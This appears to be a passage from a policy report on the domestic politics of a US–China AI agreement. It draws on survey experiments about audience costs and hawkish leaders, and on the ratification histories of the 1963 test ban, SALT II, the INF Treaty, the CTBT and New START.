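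Later experiments suggest that less of the penalty comes from anger at a leader for breaking their word. When a president threatens war and then backs down, some people dislike the inconsistency, but some dislike the threat itself, whatever happens next. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, call the second reaction a belligerence cost and designed an experiment to separate the two. They concluded that the usual design may overestimate how much people care about inconsistency. The balance between the two reactions also depended on the leader's supporters. In related experiments, hawks worried that inconsistency damages a country's reputation, while doves worried just as much about the damage done by belligerence.

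A researcher running an experiment on an AI agreement could easily make the same mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 percent of people approve of a president who never signs a deal with China, 44 percent approve of one who signs and keeps it, and 41 percent approve of one who signs and then breaks it. A researcher who compared only the first president with the last would find a drop of 9 points and might call all of it an audience cost. But 6 of those points come from signing the deal at all. A president who has signed has already lost them, so only the other 3 points discourage breaking the deal.

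People may also think a leader who backs down has failed. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs* found that most of the penalty in these experiments comes from perceived incompetence, because the leader did not get the result people wanted. Earlier experiments could not separate this from dislike of inconsistency, since a story about a president backing down also changes what readers expect to happen next. Someone who reads that a president has abandoned an AI deal may assume China cheated, or that a dangerous race will follow, and disapprove for that reason. If so, a president who left the deal and then kept the American lead without an accident might lose very little public support. Beijing would then have less reason to rely on American voters to enforce an agreement.

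Most of these experiments concern threats to use force, whereas a limit on AI is a promise of restraint. The closest military equivalent is a promise to stay out of a war. Levy and colleagues found that Americans punish a president both for dropping a threat and for entering a conflict after promising to stay out. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs* (2022) repeated the experiment in the summer of 2021. People still punished the dropped threat, but they were no less supportive of a president who broke the promise to stay out than of one who behaved consistently. One failed replication does not prove that the original result was wrong, and Americans' views of military action may have changed between the two surveys. Still, the evidence that voters punish leaders for breaking promises of restraint is shaky.

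The closest experiment to a test of how people react to a broken treaty is about trade. Chaudoin (2014), in *Promises or policies*, told some respondents that their leader's trade policy broke an earlier commitment. Only people with no opinion on trade reacted to this. Those who already had a view judged the leader by the policy itself.

This goes further than Snyder and Borghard's suggestion that voters care more about policy than about consistency. An American who wants limits on AI would be angry at a president who scrapped them, but apparently about as angry if the president had never promised anything. One who dislikes the limits would be pleased either way. The promise itself adds pressure only through undecided voters. If a third of voters were undecided and a broken promise lowered their approval of the president by 15 points, overall approval would fall by 5 points.

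The public may be more likely to punish a president for breaking a promise on AI than on trade, because fewer people have settled views about how to limit computing power than about tariffs. But people without opinions on a subject also tend to pay little attention to it, and may never hear that the president broke a promise. Tomz's finding about politically active citizens points the other way, since they are likely to notice. But they are also likely to have firm opinions, and on trade at least, people with opinions did not react. The two results may differ because one concerns a military crisis, in which the country's honor seems to be at stake, and the other an economic agreement. Whether an AI agreement resembled the first or the second would depend a good deal on how politicians described it.

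### What conciliation costs a hawk or a dove

The most useful experiment on the penalty for looking soft is about China. Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, tested the old saying that only Nixon could go to China, meaning that a hardliner (a hawk) can make peace with an enemy more easily than a dove can. Mattes and Weeks (2018), writing about the research for a general audience, describe a survey of 1,200 Americans in April and May 2017. Respondents read about a fictional President Richards in 2027, when relations with China were very tense and the Arctic was a flash point. The researchers randomly made Richards a hawk or a dove, and a Democrat or a Republican. In half the stories he withdrew troops and canceled military exercises in the Arctic, and in the other half he changed nothing.

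The conciliatory gesture raised disapproval of a dovish president by 35 percentage points and of a hawkish one by 12. Respondents then learned how China had reacted. If China took advantage of the gesture, they punished both presidents, but the dove more. If China reacted in a friendly way, the hawk gained support while the dove still lost some.

Mattes and Weeks found two reasons for the hawk's advantage. Respondents were more confident that a conciliatory policy served the national interest when a hawk chose it, and they came to see the hawk as a moderate. A dove who chooses the same policy confirms skeptical voters' existing suspicions.

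These results show that the political penalty for looking soft can be large, but it may be smaller for an AI agreement. President Richards withdrew his forces without getting any promise from China in return, while an AI agreement would give a president Chinese commitments to point to. Some Americans also want limits on AI for their own sake, and respondents had no comparable reason to want fewer troops in the Arctic. On the other hand, a real president would probably face several senators calling him weak on television, whereas respondents saw none.

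Looking weak can hurt a president even among people who agree with the policy. *Issue Image Tradeoffs* (Friedman 2022) analyzes survey data on American elections and finds that voters favored hawkish candidates, after controlling for how closely the candidates' positions matched the voters' own. They did so because hawkish candidates seemed to be stronger leaders, though not more decent or compassionate ones. An accompanying experiment confirmed that hawkish positions make a leader seem strong. A voter might therefore tell a pollster that an AI treaty is a good idea and still think less of the president who signs it. Polls that ask only about the treaty would not measure this effect, but a president's campaign advisers would probably consider it.

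Politicians who know more than voters have their own reasons to trust a hawk. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, explain why with a formal model of arms control, in which a president negotiates a treaty that a less well-informed legislator has to approve. The president knows whether the rival will comply, but the legislator does not. Each politician weighs the cost of military spending against what that spending wins abroad:

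*U* = (1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *r*)

Here *m* is the share of its resources that the country spends on the military, *r* is the rival's share, and *g* is how much the politician values the international prize compared with spending at home. Hawks have a higher *g*. In an invented example, the United States now spends 15 percent of its resources on the military and its rival spends 10 percent. A treaty would cut these shares to 12.5 and 5 percent. The hawk has a *g* of 0.625 and the dove a *g* of 0.4.

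| President | Value of having no treaty | Value if the rival complies | Value if the rival cheats and stays at 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 1.225 | 1.321 | 1.222 |
| Dove | 1.090 | 1.161 | 1.097 |

Both presidents prefer the treaty if the rival will comply. If the rival will cheat, the hawk would rather have no treaty, but the dove would still sign, because the dove wanted to cut military spending anyway. A senator can therefore infer from the hawk's signature, but not from the dove's, that the rival will probably comply.

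A dovish president can make up for this by winning over a well-informed hawk, such as a senior member of the Senate Armed Services Committee. If that senator is hawkish enough, the endorsement reassures colleagues even when they know the president gave a favor in return. Kreps and colleagues call this concession a ratification premium, and it is usually more defense spending in areas the treaty does not cover. In their view, doves can get treaties approved too, but have to concede more than hawks do.

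For an AI agreement, the premium might be more money for military AI or tighter controls on chip exports to China. Chinese leaders could object to either. They might tolerate extra US spending on submarines to get a missile treaty, but they would be less likely to accept tighter chip controls to get a cap on computing power. A concession that satisfies the sixty-seventh senator could therefore push the deal outside China's win-set. An incident channel would not need a Senate vote, so it might not need a premium.

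Donald Trump might not have the hawk's advantage. Before he met North Korea's leader in 2018, Mattes and Weeks thought his reputation would help him at home, while Kreps, Saunders and Schultz were skeptical. The same doubt applies to China, because the advantage depends on voters believing that the president would not normally want the deal. A president who imposes tariffs on China but enjoys summits with Xi Jinping may look to some voters like a hawk and to others like someone who just wants a deal.

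Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, used survey experiments to study how Americans judge a president's choices in a crisis, and found that party cues strongly affected those judgments. The results imply that members of Congress gain by acting as people expect of their party, while presidents gain by doing the opposite. A Republican president might therefore benefit politically from an AI agreement that Republican senators have good reason to attack.

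The hawk's advantage may disappear in China. Goldfien argues that it exists because voters know less than their leaders and need some sign that a deal is wise. The senior officials who can hold some autocrats to account are usually well informed about foreign affairs, so they don't need a hawk to reassure them. Ordinary citizens are less well informed but cannot vote the leader out. A dovish autocrat is therefore freer to pursue better relations, and foreign leaders also find doves more willing partners. On this reasoning, the best pairing for an agreement is a hawk in Washington and a dove in Beijing, though few people in Washington would call Xi a dove. Goldfien supports the theory with two successful cases, Ronald Reagan with Mikhail Gorbachev and Menachem Begin with Anwar Sadat. Two successes cannot show how often the same pairing fails or how often other pairings succeed.

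### Fair terms, hostile words and matching concessions

People also judge a deal by how much their own side gets. In *A Preference for War*, Gottfried and Trager asked a large national sample of American adults about a real dispute in which the United States and Russia claim the same resource-rich Arctic territory. They varied how the two countries divided it and how aggressively Russia talked. In *Aggressive Rhetoric and Effective Coercion*, a commentary on the experiment, McManus stresses that when Russia's language was more aggressive, fewer Americans approved of peaceful bargains that gave the United States less than half of the territory, and more approved of a successful war.

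Hostile language from Beijing could therefore shrink the American win-set even if the text of an agreement stayed the same. Such language matters more for AI than for territory because an even split is harder to recognize. Half of a piece of land is fairly obvious, but the two countries would probably disagree about what a fair cap on computing power was. Each public could sincerely believe it was getting less than half, and insults from the other government would make that belief easier to hold.

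How a president presents the outcome should matter as well. Trager and Vavreck found that, of the outcomes they tested, approval was highest when a foreign state made a concession. The White House would therefore have an incentive to describe an AI agreement as a Chinese concession. Chinese officials would have a similar incentive to describe it at home as an American one, and each government could see what the other was saying.

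Americans are more willing to make a concession if the rival makes a large one first, but their willingness depends heavily on who is ahead. In two experiments in April and May 2021, about 4,600 Americans read that a Russian leader was closing military bases in the Arctic, and then said whether the United States should close some of its own. In one scenario, the United States began with nine bases and Russia with seven. If Russia closed one base, 37 percent wanted to reciprocate, and if it closed five, 45 percent did. In the other scenario, Russia began with nine bases and the United States with seven. Only 18 percent wanted to reciprocate if Russia closed one base, but 44 percent did if it closed seven, which left the United States ahead.

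The Russian leader's reputation sometimes mattered too. When the United States was ahead and Russia closed one base, 30 percent of Americans wanted to reciprocate if the Russian leader was a hawk and 46 percent if he was a dove. When Russia stayed ahead after closing a base, his reputation made almost no difference. Respondents were far more likely to believe that the dove wanted peace, but this did not persuade them to accept a weaker position. A reputation for toughness may help a leader win support for a deal at home while making the other country's public more suspicious of it.

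If these reactions carry over to AI, an American who thinks the United States is ahead should be more open to matching a Chinese concession than one who thinks it is behind or about to lose its lead. News of an impressive Chinese model could then reduce support for an agreement, even though it would also make a unilateral American pause less useful. A large, visible cut in China's computing power might also win over many more people than a promise to share some safety tests. But averaged across both kinds of Russian leader, support for reciprocating stayed below half in every version of the story, so a generous first move does not guarantee a majority.

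### Choosing rules for AI

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries about their preferences for AI rules in December 2025, including 2,012 Americans and 2,036 people in China. They used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between pairs of proposals whose features vary at random, to measure how much each feature adds to a proposal's appeal. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals about AI in the workplace, policing and war. The proposals varied in whether the rules aimed at people's safety or at innovation, whether governments or technology companies wrote them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally.

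Across all seven countries, a proposal was 12.5 percentage points more likely to win if it aimed at safety instead of innovation, and 2.9 points more likely if it was international. Among Americans, safety added 16.8 points, while international rules added 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In China, safety added 1.3 points, also statistically uncertain, and international rules made a proposal 4 points less likely to win. Chinese respondents cared much more about who wrote the rules. Their support for a proposal fell by 10.5 points if technology companies wrote them instead of the government, compared with 2.8 points among Americans.

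The study's estimates imply the following chances that a proposal for government rules would win a comparison:

| Government rules | Americans | Chinese respondents |
|---|---|---|
| For safety, national | 60% | 58% |
| For safety, international | 60% | 54% |
| For innovation, national | 43% | 57% |
| For innovation, international | 43% | 53% |

Americans seem to care a great deal about the purpose of the rules and very little about whether other countries share them. This is mildly encouraging for an AI agreement, since working with other countries did not make safety rules less popular. It also suggests that a president who turned a popular national rule into an international one would take on the difficulties of negotiation and ratification for little gain in public support.

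People who wanted their country to work with others even at some cost to its sovereignty preferred international rules, while people who put sovereignty first showed essentially no preference for them. Across the seven countries, international rules gained 5 points of support for warfare, more than for the workplace or policing. But on warfare the Americans were indifferent, and the Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules. The publics of the two countries that would have to agree on military AI were less enthusiastic about international limits than most of the others.

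In China, the result may reflect the government's emphasis on sovereignty, or a habit of giving interviewers safe answers. Chinese respondents still chose international safety rules more than half the time when the government wrote them, and they rated all kinds of proposals highly, so the result does not show that they oppose all cooperation. The four-point effect is also small compared with how much the Party leadership could shift public opinion by endorsing an agreement.

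The survey's most important limitation for this report is that it described international regulation as rules "agreed internationally by many countries", without mentioning an agreement with China or with the United States. An American could have pictured Britain, Germany and Japan. The survey therefore does not measure how much the public would punish a leader for seeming soft by making a bilateral AI deal. The experiment also did not test warnings that the rival will win the AI race, so it does not measure the effect of race framing, which presents AI as a contest that one country must win.

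Together with the Arctic experiment, the results suggest that Americans object to cooperating with a rival rather than to cooperation itself. American respondents were indifferent to sharing AI rules with many countries, but they disapproved of a concession to China, even from a hawk. The comparison is only a rough guide, because the two surveys were eight years apart and asked about very different things. A sharper test would keep the limit the same and vary who else accepts it. One group would read that the United States is capping the computing power used to train AI models. A second would read that China has agreed to the same cap, and a third that China has also agreed to inspections. Half of each group would then read that critics say the deal lets China catch up. If support dropped when China was mentioned, the penalty for seeming soft would be real. If it dropped only among respondents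 who read the criticism, the penalty would depend on whether anyone with a large audience opposed the deal.

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared "elite" respondents, who had high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs, with people who had none of these. The elite group's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker, while the two groups did not differ reliably on international rules. Few of the elite respondents would have been senators or technology executives. But if policymakers share the outlook of the social class many of them come from, they will feel less urgency about AI safety than the voters they represent.

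### From survey answers to political pressure

Respondents in these experiments know that their answers have no consequences, and many read quickly. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, 44 percent of the Americans failed a question designed to catch inattentive readers. The question was difficult, and excluding those who failed it barely changed the results. Inattention seems to have made the answers noisier without biasing them.

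The weakness of some of the preferences is more worrying. The survey showed its three topics in random order, and the preference for international rules was 2.8 points stronger for a topic that came third than for one that came first. That difference is about as large as the average preference itself. If answering similar questions for a few minutes can shift the preference this much, months of political argument could easily erase or reverse it. The preference for safety is much larger and did not vary reliably with the order, so it is a firmer basis for predictions.

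Most of the experiments also measured reactions within minutes of participants reading a story. The 23-point difference between Mattes and Weeks's hawk and dove reflects first impressions of a fictional president. Voters have had years to grow loyal to a real president or to dislike him, so one decision should change fewer minds. By the next election, they may remember an AI deal mainly for what happened afterwards, or may have forgotten it. But real opponents would repeat their case for months, which could make the penalty larger than one produced by a single paragraph in a survey.

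In the 2021 experiments on Russia, respondents who resembled politicians in age, sex, education, income and interest in politics reacted much as everyone else did. This is some evidence that leaders share the public's suspicion of a rival's gesture. But politicians might still react differently because they have advisers and intelligence reports, and none of those respondents had to decide anything. The result also doesn't show how far a politician would give way to voters who disagreed.

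Voters cannot punish a deal they have not noticed. In December 2010, shortly before the Senate voted on New START, a majority of Americans supported the treaty, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons. But in the Pew survey that Kreps and colleagues cite, 52 percent had heard only a little about it and 31 percent nothing. Survey experiments tell every respondent about the deal, so they come closest to predicting public reaction when an agreement has already become a major political issue. A joint pause would probably become one, but an incident channel might not.

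## The record of nuclear arms control

The nuclear agreements that American presidents negotiated, mostly with Moscow, offer evidence that survey experiments cannot about what senators do when a real treaty reaches them. Pollsters asked about these agreements for decades, and the Senate voted on most of them. The sample is small and probably overstates how easily treaties pass, since presidents prefer to submit treaties they expect the Senate to approve.

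Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, compared more than 500 surveys with the US government's decisions on four arms control efforts between 1945 and 1980, and drew up a scale of public influence. Support below 50 percent rarely moves decision-makers. A popular president can defy a majority of 50 to 59 percent, though this gives opponents a chance to challenge the decision. At 60 to 69 percent the public tends to prevail even against powerful government agencies, at 70 to 79 percent opponents stop challenging the decision, and above 80 percent all opposition disappears. If the scale is right, the Senate should never reject a treaty that more than 80 percent of Americans support.

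### The test ban of 1963

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew later died of radiation poisoning. Protests against nuclear testing followed. In Graham's surveys, an average of 60 percent of Americans between 1946 and 1963 wanted their country to go on testing, which does not support the conclusion historians have often drawn that fear of fallout turned Americans against the tests. However, an average of 67 percent supported an agreement with the Soviet Union to stop testing.

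Two surveys in 1955 and 1956 showed that many Americans opposed stopping US hydrogen bomb tests alone but supported a joint ban. When asked whether the United States should stop its tests, 80 percent said no and 15 percent said yes. The interviewers then asked the 80 percent about an agreement under which every country, including Russia, would stop, and 62 percent of them were in favor, or 50 percent of the whole public. Adding the 15 percent who would have stopped anyway gives 65 percent for a joint ban.

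Americans did not trust the Soviet Union. In a 1957 Minnesota poll, 80 percent of respondents thought they could not count on it to keep a test ban. This distrust made Americans unwilling to stop testing alone, but they did not reject a mutual ban. That is encouraging for an AI agreement because it suggests that public support for a limit can be higher when a rival accepts it too.

Dwight Eisenhower began a testing moratorium in 1958, but Graham thinks it never had firm public support. The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission opposed it from the start. In 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing and set off 50 atmospheric explosions within 60 days. John F. Kennedy then resumed American tests, first underground and later in the atmosphere.

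Kennedy wanted a treaty banning all tests, but Moscow refused the on-site inspections that Washington demanded for underground explosions. A complete ban was also ten votes short in the Senate, according to a private count in the spring of 1963. Kennedy settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, which needed no inspectors. As the theory of two-level games predicts, the negotiators dropped the part hardest to ratify and kept the rest. The Soviets made no concession in response to American domestic pressure. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, believed that the American demand for inspections was itself meant to satisfy American public opinion.

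Domestic public opinion was one of several influences on the American position. Declassified documents published by the National Security Archive show that officials also worried about world opinion, pressure from allies and the spread of nuclear weapons.

The campaign for ratification lasted less than two months. Kennedy spoke on television, sent senators to the signing in Moscow and won the support of Eisenhower and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officers. The chiefs wanted and received assurances that underground testing would continue. About 30 groups that favored arms control also lobbied for the treaty. The Senate approved it 80 to 19.

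Graham's surveys suggest that the public needed little convincing, although the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* says Kennedy convinced "a fearful public and a divided Senate". Polls released after negotiators agreed on the text showed support from above 60 percent to above 80 percent, and hostile senators saw no political benefit in a long fight. Kennedy had not known about this support when he gave up on a complete ban, and some of his advisers thought he later regretted giving it up. But even with public support, a complete ban would have faced the chiefs' objections and the Soviet refusal of inspections.

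### SALT II: support for talks but not for the treaty

Jimmy Carter signed SALT II, a treaty limiting American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, in June 1979. About 70 percent of Americans had supported negotiations throughout the 1970s, but Graham found that support for the treaty itself never rose much above 40 percent. By autumn 1979, slightly more people opposed it than supported it.

Carter's pollster, Pat Caddell, took support for negotiations as a sign that people would support the SALT II treaty. Opinion specialists at the State Department disagreed, and surveys that asked the same people both questions showed that the specialists were right. Polls about AI are easy to misread in the same way, because people who want Washington and Beijing to agree on limits have not yet seen what the United States would have to give up.

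The administration sent hundreds of officials around the country to explain the treaty to local opinion leaders, but only about 6 percent of the public could name an advantage related to its purpose. Its best-known opponents, the Committee on the Present Danger, talked about Soviet nuclear strength and the need for more military spending. Americans were already becoming more hawkish, and Graham thinks the committee reduced support for the treaty by at most 10 percentage points.

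The treaty would have made the Soviet Union destroy several hundred long-range missiles and the United States none. Officials left this until near the end of their speeches because their experts considered the number strategically trivial. That was probably a mistake, because support for the treaty depended heavily on confidence in the American negotiators, and a visible Soviet concession would have been good evidence that they had bargained well.

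General Edward Rowny, who had represented the Joint Chiefs in the SALT II talks and came to oppose the treaty, recalled in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' oral history *Edward L. Rowny* that it had about 55 votes. In late December 1979 the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and a few days later Carter asked the Senate to postpone the debate. Informal counts had already suggested that the treaty might lose, so the invasion may have spared him a defeat.

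Both countries nevertheless kept to the treaty's terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II* (2022). Ronald Reagan had attacked the treaty as a candidate, but as president he observed it for most of that time as a matter of policy. An unratified agreement can therefore survive for years, even under a president who dislikes it. Satellites helped by letting each side count the other's missile silos.

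### The freeze movement and Reagan's treaty

Reagan took office in 1981 intending to build up American nuclear forces before entering new talks. *Freeze!*, a book review from the Arms Control Association, reports that 70 percent of Americans told Gallup that September that nuclear war was a real possibility. Many of them supported a proposal by Randall Forsberg, a young defense researcher, for both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. This "freeze" is the closest nuclear parallel to a joint pause in AI development. In a 1982 poll cited in Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*, 57 percent of Americans wanted an immediate freeze. The campaign produced the largest political demonstration the country had seen, and the Democratic Party put the freeze in its presidential platform.

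The freeze never became policy, but the movement may have changed what Reagan did. Knopf (1998) found in *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* that protest was a significant cause of American willingness to enter strategic arms talks during the Cold War. Looking back on this work in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, Knopf (2018) concluded that the freeze pushed Reagan to meet Soviet negotiators earlier than he had planned and to prepare proposals faster, but that protesters had little influence over the terms once serious bargaining began.

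Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that the Reagan administration adapted its policy to the public mood, even though Reagan accused "Soviet agents" of instigating the freeze campaign and his officials lobbied hard against freeze resolutions in Congress. Terry Dolan, a conservative activist, complained at the time that the peace movement had "co-opted the administration". Reagan acknowledged the influence of protests in Europe, where American missiles were due to arrive, but claimed to ignore those at home. Some observers give Reagan, rather than the protesters, almost all the credit for nuclear arms control.

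The freeze movement's influence on Congress is also disputed. In December 1982, Congress held up money for a new missile, the MX. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credited the movement with this rebellion but noted that Congress had delayed the program without killing it.

Knopf's more modest claim seems right, since the protests came before Reagan changed course and the administration clearly worried about them. Graham adds that the movement lost force once Reagan resumed talks and softened his language. A government facing a popular movement for an AI pause might likewise open talks with Beijing to calm the public, without intending to pause development.

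Proposals made partly to calm public protest can still become policy. In 1981, partly in response to protests in Europe, Reagan proposed eliminating a whole class of medium-range missiles. Many of his aides expected Moscow to refuse, and it did until Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and each country's inspectors visited the other's bases.

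Large majorities of Americans approved of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Conservative groups ran advertisements comparing Reagan to Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who had appeased Hitler, but the Senate approved the treaty in 1988 by 93 votes to 5. Intrusive inspections therefore do not always prevent a treaty's approval, but this one had a hawkish president behind it, a Soviet leader whom Americans increasingly liked, and terms that required the Soviet Union to give up twice as much as the United States.

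Survey experiments suggest that a hawkish leader can lose much less support than a dovish one for making the same concession. Graham found a smaller effect in polls on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which Richard Nixon signed in 1972 and the Senate approved by 88 votes to 2. Only about 10 percent of the public supported the treaty because it was Nixon's, and it would have passed without their support. Being a hawk may help a president more in winning over senators of the president's own party than in winning over the public.

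### The popular treaty that failed

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty extended the 1963 ban to underground tests. In a June 1999 poll reported by Cerniello in *White House, Key Senators Intensify Push for CTBT*, 82 percent of Americans, including 80 percent of Republicans, wanted the United States to ratify it. A coalition that supported the treaty commissioned the poll but used one Democratic and one Republican polling firm. In October the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, leaving supporters 19 votes short of the required two-thirds.

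The opponents had organized first. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused for two years to hold hearings, while Senator Jon Kyl quietly recruited Republicans to vote no. Kyl had the 34 he needed by September 14, according to the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong*, and 42 by the end of the month. The Democrats did not know this and kept demanding a vote. When Trent Lott, the Republican leader, suddenly offered one, they accepted on October 1, partly because refusing would have looked foolish. Some also thought a defeat would give them a good issue in the 2000 election.

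Bill Clinton launched a serious campaign only in the last days before the vote. By then 62 senators wanted to postpone it, but that required unanimous consent, and a few opponents refused. Lubell, a lobbyist for American physicists, blamed the White House for avoiding Republican internationalists such as Richard Lugar for two years, even though it needed their votes.

Kyl (1999) argued in *The Real Story* that the Senate rejected the treaty simply because it was a bad one. Opponents doubted that the United States could keep its weapons reliable without testing them, or detect very small foreign tests. The directors of the weapons laboratories added to the first doubt when they testified that their program for maintaining weapons without tests would not be complete for years. These concerns were real, and Lugar, a longtime supporter of arms control, voted no. But 62 senators had asked for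 a delay, which suggests that most of them did not want to kill the treaty. Addressing Republicans' doubts earlier, perhaps by attaching conditions to the treaty, might have saved it.

Republican senators took little risk by voting no. In the week after the vote, half of Americans were unaware of it, according to Pew Research Center's *Senate Test Ban Vote Little Noticed, Less Understood* (1999). Overall, 47 percent called the rejection a bad thing and 26 percent a good thing. Among people who had heard something about the senators' reasons, 35 percent called it a good thing, compared with 21 percent of those who had not. Republicans split evenly, 37 percent to 37 percent. Pew's question differed from the June poll's, so these figures do not measure a fall in support. But they suggest that much of the Republican support was weak and gave way once the party's senators opposed the treaty.

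Graham's scale fits this case poorly, since support above 80 percent was supposed to overcome all opposition. A defender could reply that Graham relied on many surveys, whereas this was a single poll paid for by one side. Even so, the scale does not account for whether people will notice the vote.

### New START and the price of votes

In April 2010, Barack Obama signed New START, a treaty with Russia that limited deployed long-range nuclear weapons. Few Americans were paying attention, so the administration had to bargain mainly with Republican senators. Jon Kyl, then the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, asked for a stronger commitment to modernizing American nuclear weapons. In August he said modernization could cost up to $10 billion more than the administration had pledged, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Senator Sets Terms for Backing New START* (2010).

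Kyl eventually obtained a commitment of $85 billion over ten years for nuclear weapons and the laboratories that maintain them (The Washington Times, 2010). The administration also committed well over $100 billion to missiles and bombers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Approval of New START Moves Nuclear Arms Control Forward*. Then, after Republicans gained seats in the November elections, Kyl said there was too little time to finish the treaty that year. A Senate staffer told Arms Control Today that "the price for New START just went up". Obama pressed for a vote anyway and wrote to senators promising to complete American missile defense plans. The treaty passed by 71 votes to 26, with 13 Republicans in favor and Kyl against.

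The spending did not win the vote of Senator Kyl, who had negotiated it. It may have made a yes vote safer for other Republicans, but they also had other reasons to support the treaty. A speech in the Congressional Record (2010) listed the treaty's supporters, including seven former commanders of American strategic nuclear forces and all the former secretaries of state and defense who had taken a public position. Peace and church groups pressed undecided senators in their home states, according to Inter Press Service. After Kyl refused to support the treaty, retired commanders seem to have provided the reassurance that Kreps and colleagues expect from a well-informed hawk.

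New START expired in February 2026, while the weapons programs continued. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Donald Trump called for a new treaty instead. No protest movement like the freeze appeared, although polling had shown public support for nuclear restraint. In an August 2024 survey described in Voice of the People's *Nuclear Weapons*, 75 percent of Americans, including 72 percent of Republicans, wanted to continue the moratorium on nuclear tests. But few politicians had reason to expect that they would lose votes by letting New START lapse.

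### Decisions in Moscow and Beijing

Soviet leaders needed the support of other powerful officials, but not of voters. *Jimmy Carter and SALT II* (American Diplomacy, 1996) describes a Soviet debate over arms control confined to the top of the Party and the military. This gave Soviet leaders a freedom that American presidents lacked. Gorbachev could accept a treaty that required his country to give up twice as many missiles as the United States without needing two-thirds of a legislature to approve it.

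Outsiders may still have influenced Gorbachev. Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* that networks of scientists and physicians from both blocs brought ideas about arms control to Soviet leaders from Nikita Khrushchev to Gorbachev, although many observers think their influence was negligible. If Evangelista is right, access to a few officials mattered far more than popular support. Scientists who advise the Chinese leadership on AI could have similar influence, if it wants to hear from them.

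China denounced the 1963 test ban as an attempt by the nuclear powers to preserve their monopoly, and it tested its first bomb the next year. It carried out its last announced test in July 1996 and signed the comprehensive test ban that September. It has never ratified that treaty, and the delay must be the Party leadership's own choice.

American politics helps explain that choice. The treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries, including China and the United States, have all ratified it. According to NTI's *United States and CTBT*, the remaining holdouts are unlikely to ratify before the United States does. By waiting, China avoids a binding obligation that its rival has refused, and the US Senate takes most of the blame. Domestic opposition in one country can therefore give the other an excuse not to ratify.

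In July 2024 Beijing suspended nuclear talks with Washington in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. Chinese leaders may have thought that continuing the talks would make them look weak at home, but the suspension also makes sense as ordinary diplomatic pressure, and it required no push from the Chinese public.

### What turned support into votes

| Agreement | Public support | Result in the Senate | What seems to have decided it |
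|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | From above 60 to above 80 percent | Approved, 80 to 19 | Military backing and published polls |
| SALT II, 1979 | About 40 percent at most | No vote | Too few senators, then Afghanistan |
| INF Treaty, 1988 | Large majority | Approved, 93 to 5 | A hawkish president and favorable terms |
| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1999 | 82 percent | Rejected, 48 to 51 | Early organization by opponents |
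| New START, 2010 | Majority, but few had heard much | Approved, 71 to 26 | Military backing and promised spending |

The 1999 vote shows that public support is not enough for ratification, but whether it is necessary is less clear. SALT II was the only one of these treaties without majority public support, and it had other problems, including a weak president and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. New START was ratified with so little public attention that majority support in the polls may have mattered mainly because it left opponents with no public opposition to exploit.

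The public had a clearer effect on whether talks took place. Protest made a test ban a top priority for Eisenhower and led Reagan to start negotiating early. Graham thinks steady support of about 70 percent for negotiating with Moscow kept strategic arms control permanently on the government's agenda. The equivalent for AI would be a public that insists on talks with China but leaves their contents to officials, companies and senators.

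Politicians can also misread the public. Around 1969, more Americans supported a planned anti-missile system than opposed it, but newspaper editorials and local protests convinced many in Congress that the public was against it, and the Senate nearly cut off its funding. An organized minority can shape a decision if nobody checks what everyone else thinks, and such a misreading can help opponents of an AI agreement as easily as its supporters.

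The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty and the 2010 New START treaty most resemble a future AI treaty. In both cases, the president won over senators with the help of people they trusted on defense. Clinton had such supporters for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, including four former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs, but he called on them too late. The lesson for supporters of an AI agreement is to recruit people whom senators trust in the same way before opponents start counting votes.

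### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

A government can photograph missile silos from space and detect most nuclear tests with seismic instruments. Satellites can spot a large data center, but they cannot show whether it is training a forbidden model or running an ordinary business service. Kennedy's approach of keeping only the parts of a ban that needed no inspectors would therefore leave little of a limit on AI training. SALT II is also a weak precedent for an informal limit on computing power, because neither the US nor China could easily confirm that the other was still complying.

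The American government controlled its nuclear weapons and could stop testing by order. Private companies build the leading American AI models, so a president who wants to limit them probably needs a law as well as an agreement. Winning over opponents with concessions would also be harder. Obama could promise money for weapons laboratories because New START limited deployed weapons, not laboratories. The government could not sensibly offer AI companies more computing power in return for accepting a cap on it. Money might still help win support for shared safety tests, which the government could pay for.

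Arms control was slow even when it succeeded. The SALT II talks took more than six years, and New START took eight months to go from signature to a vote. An AI treaty that took as long might regulate methods that developers had already abandoned. This strengthens the case for promises that governments can revise quickly.

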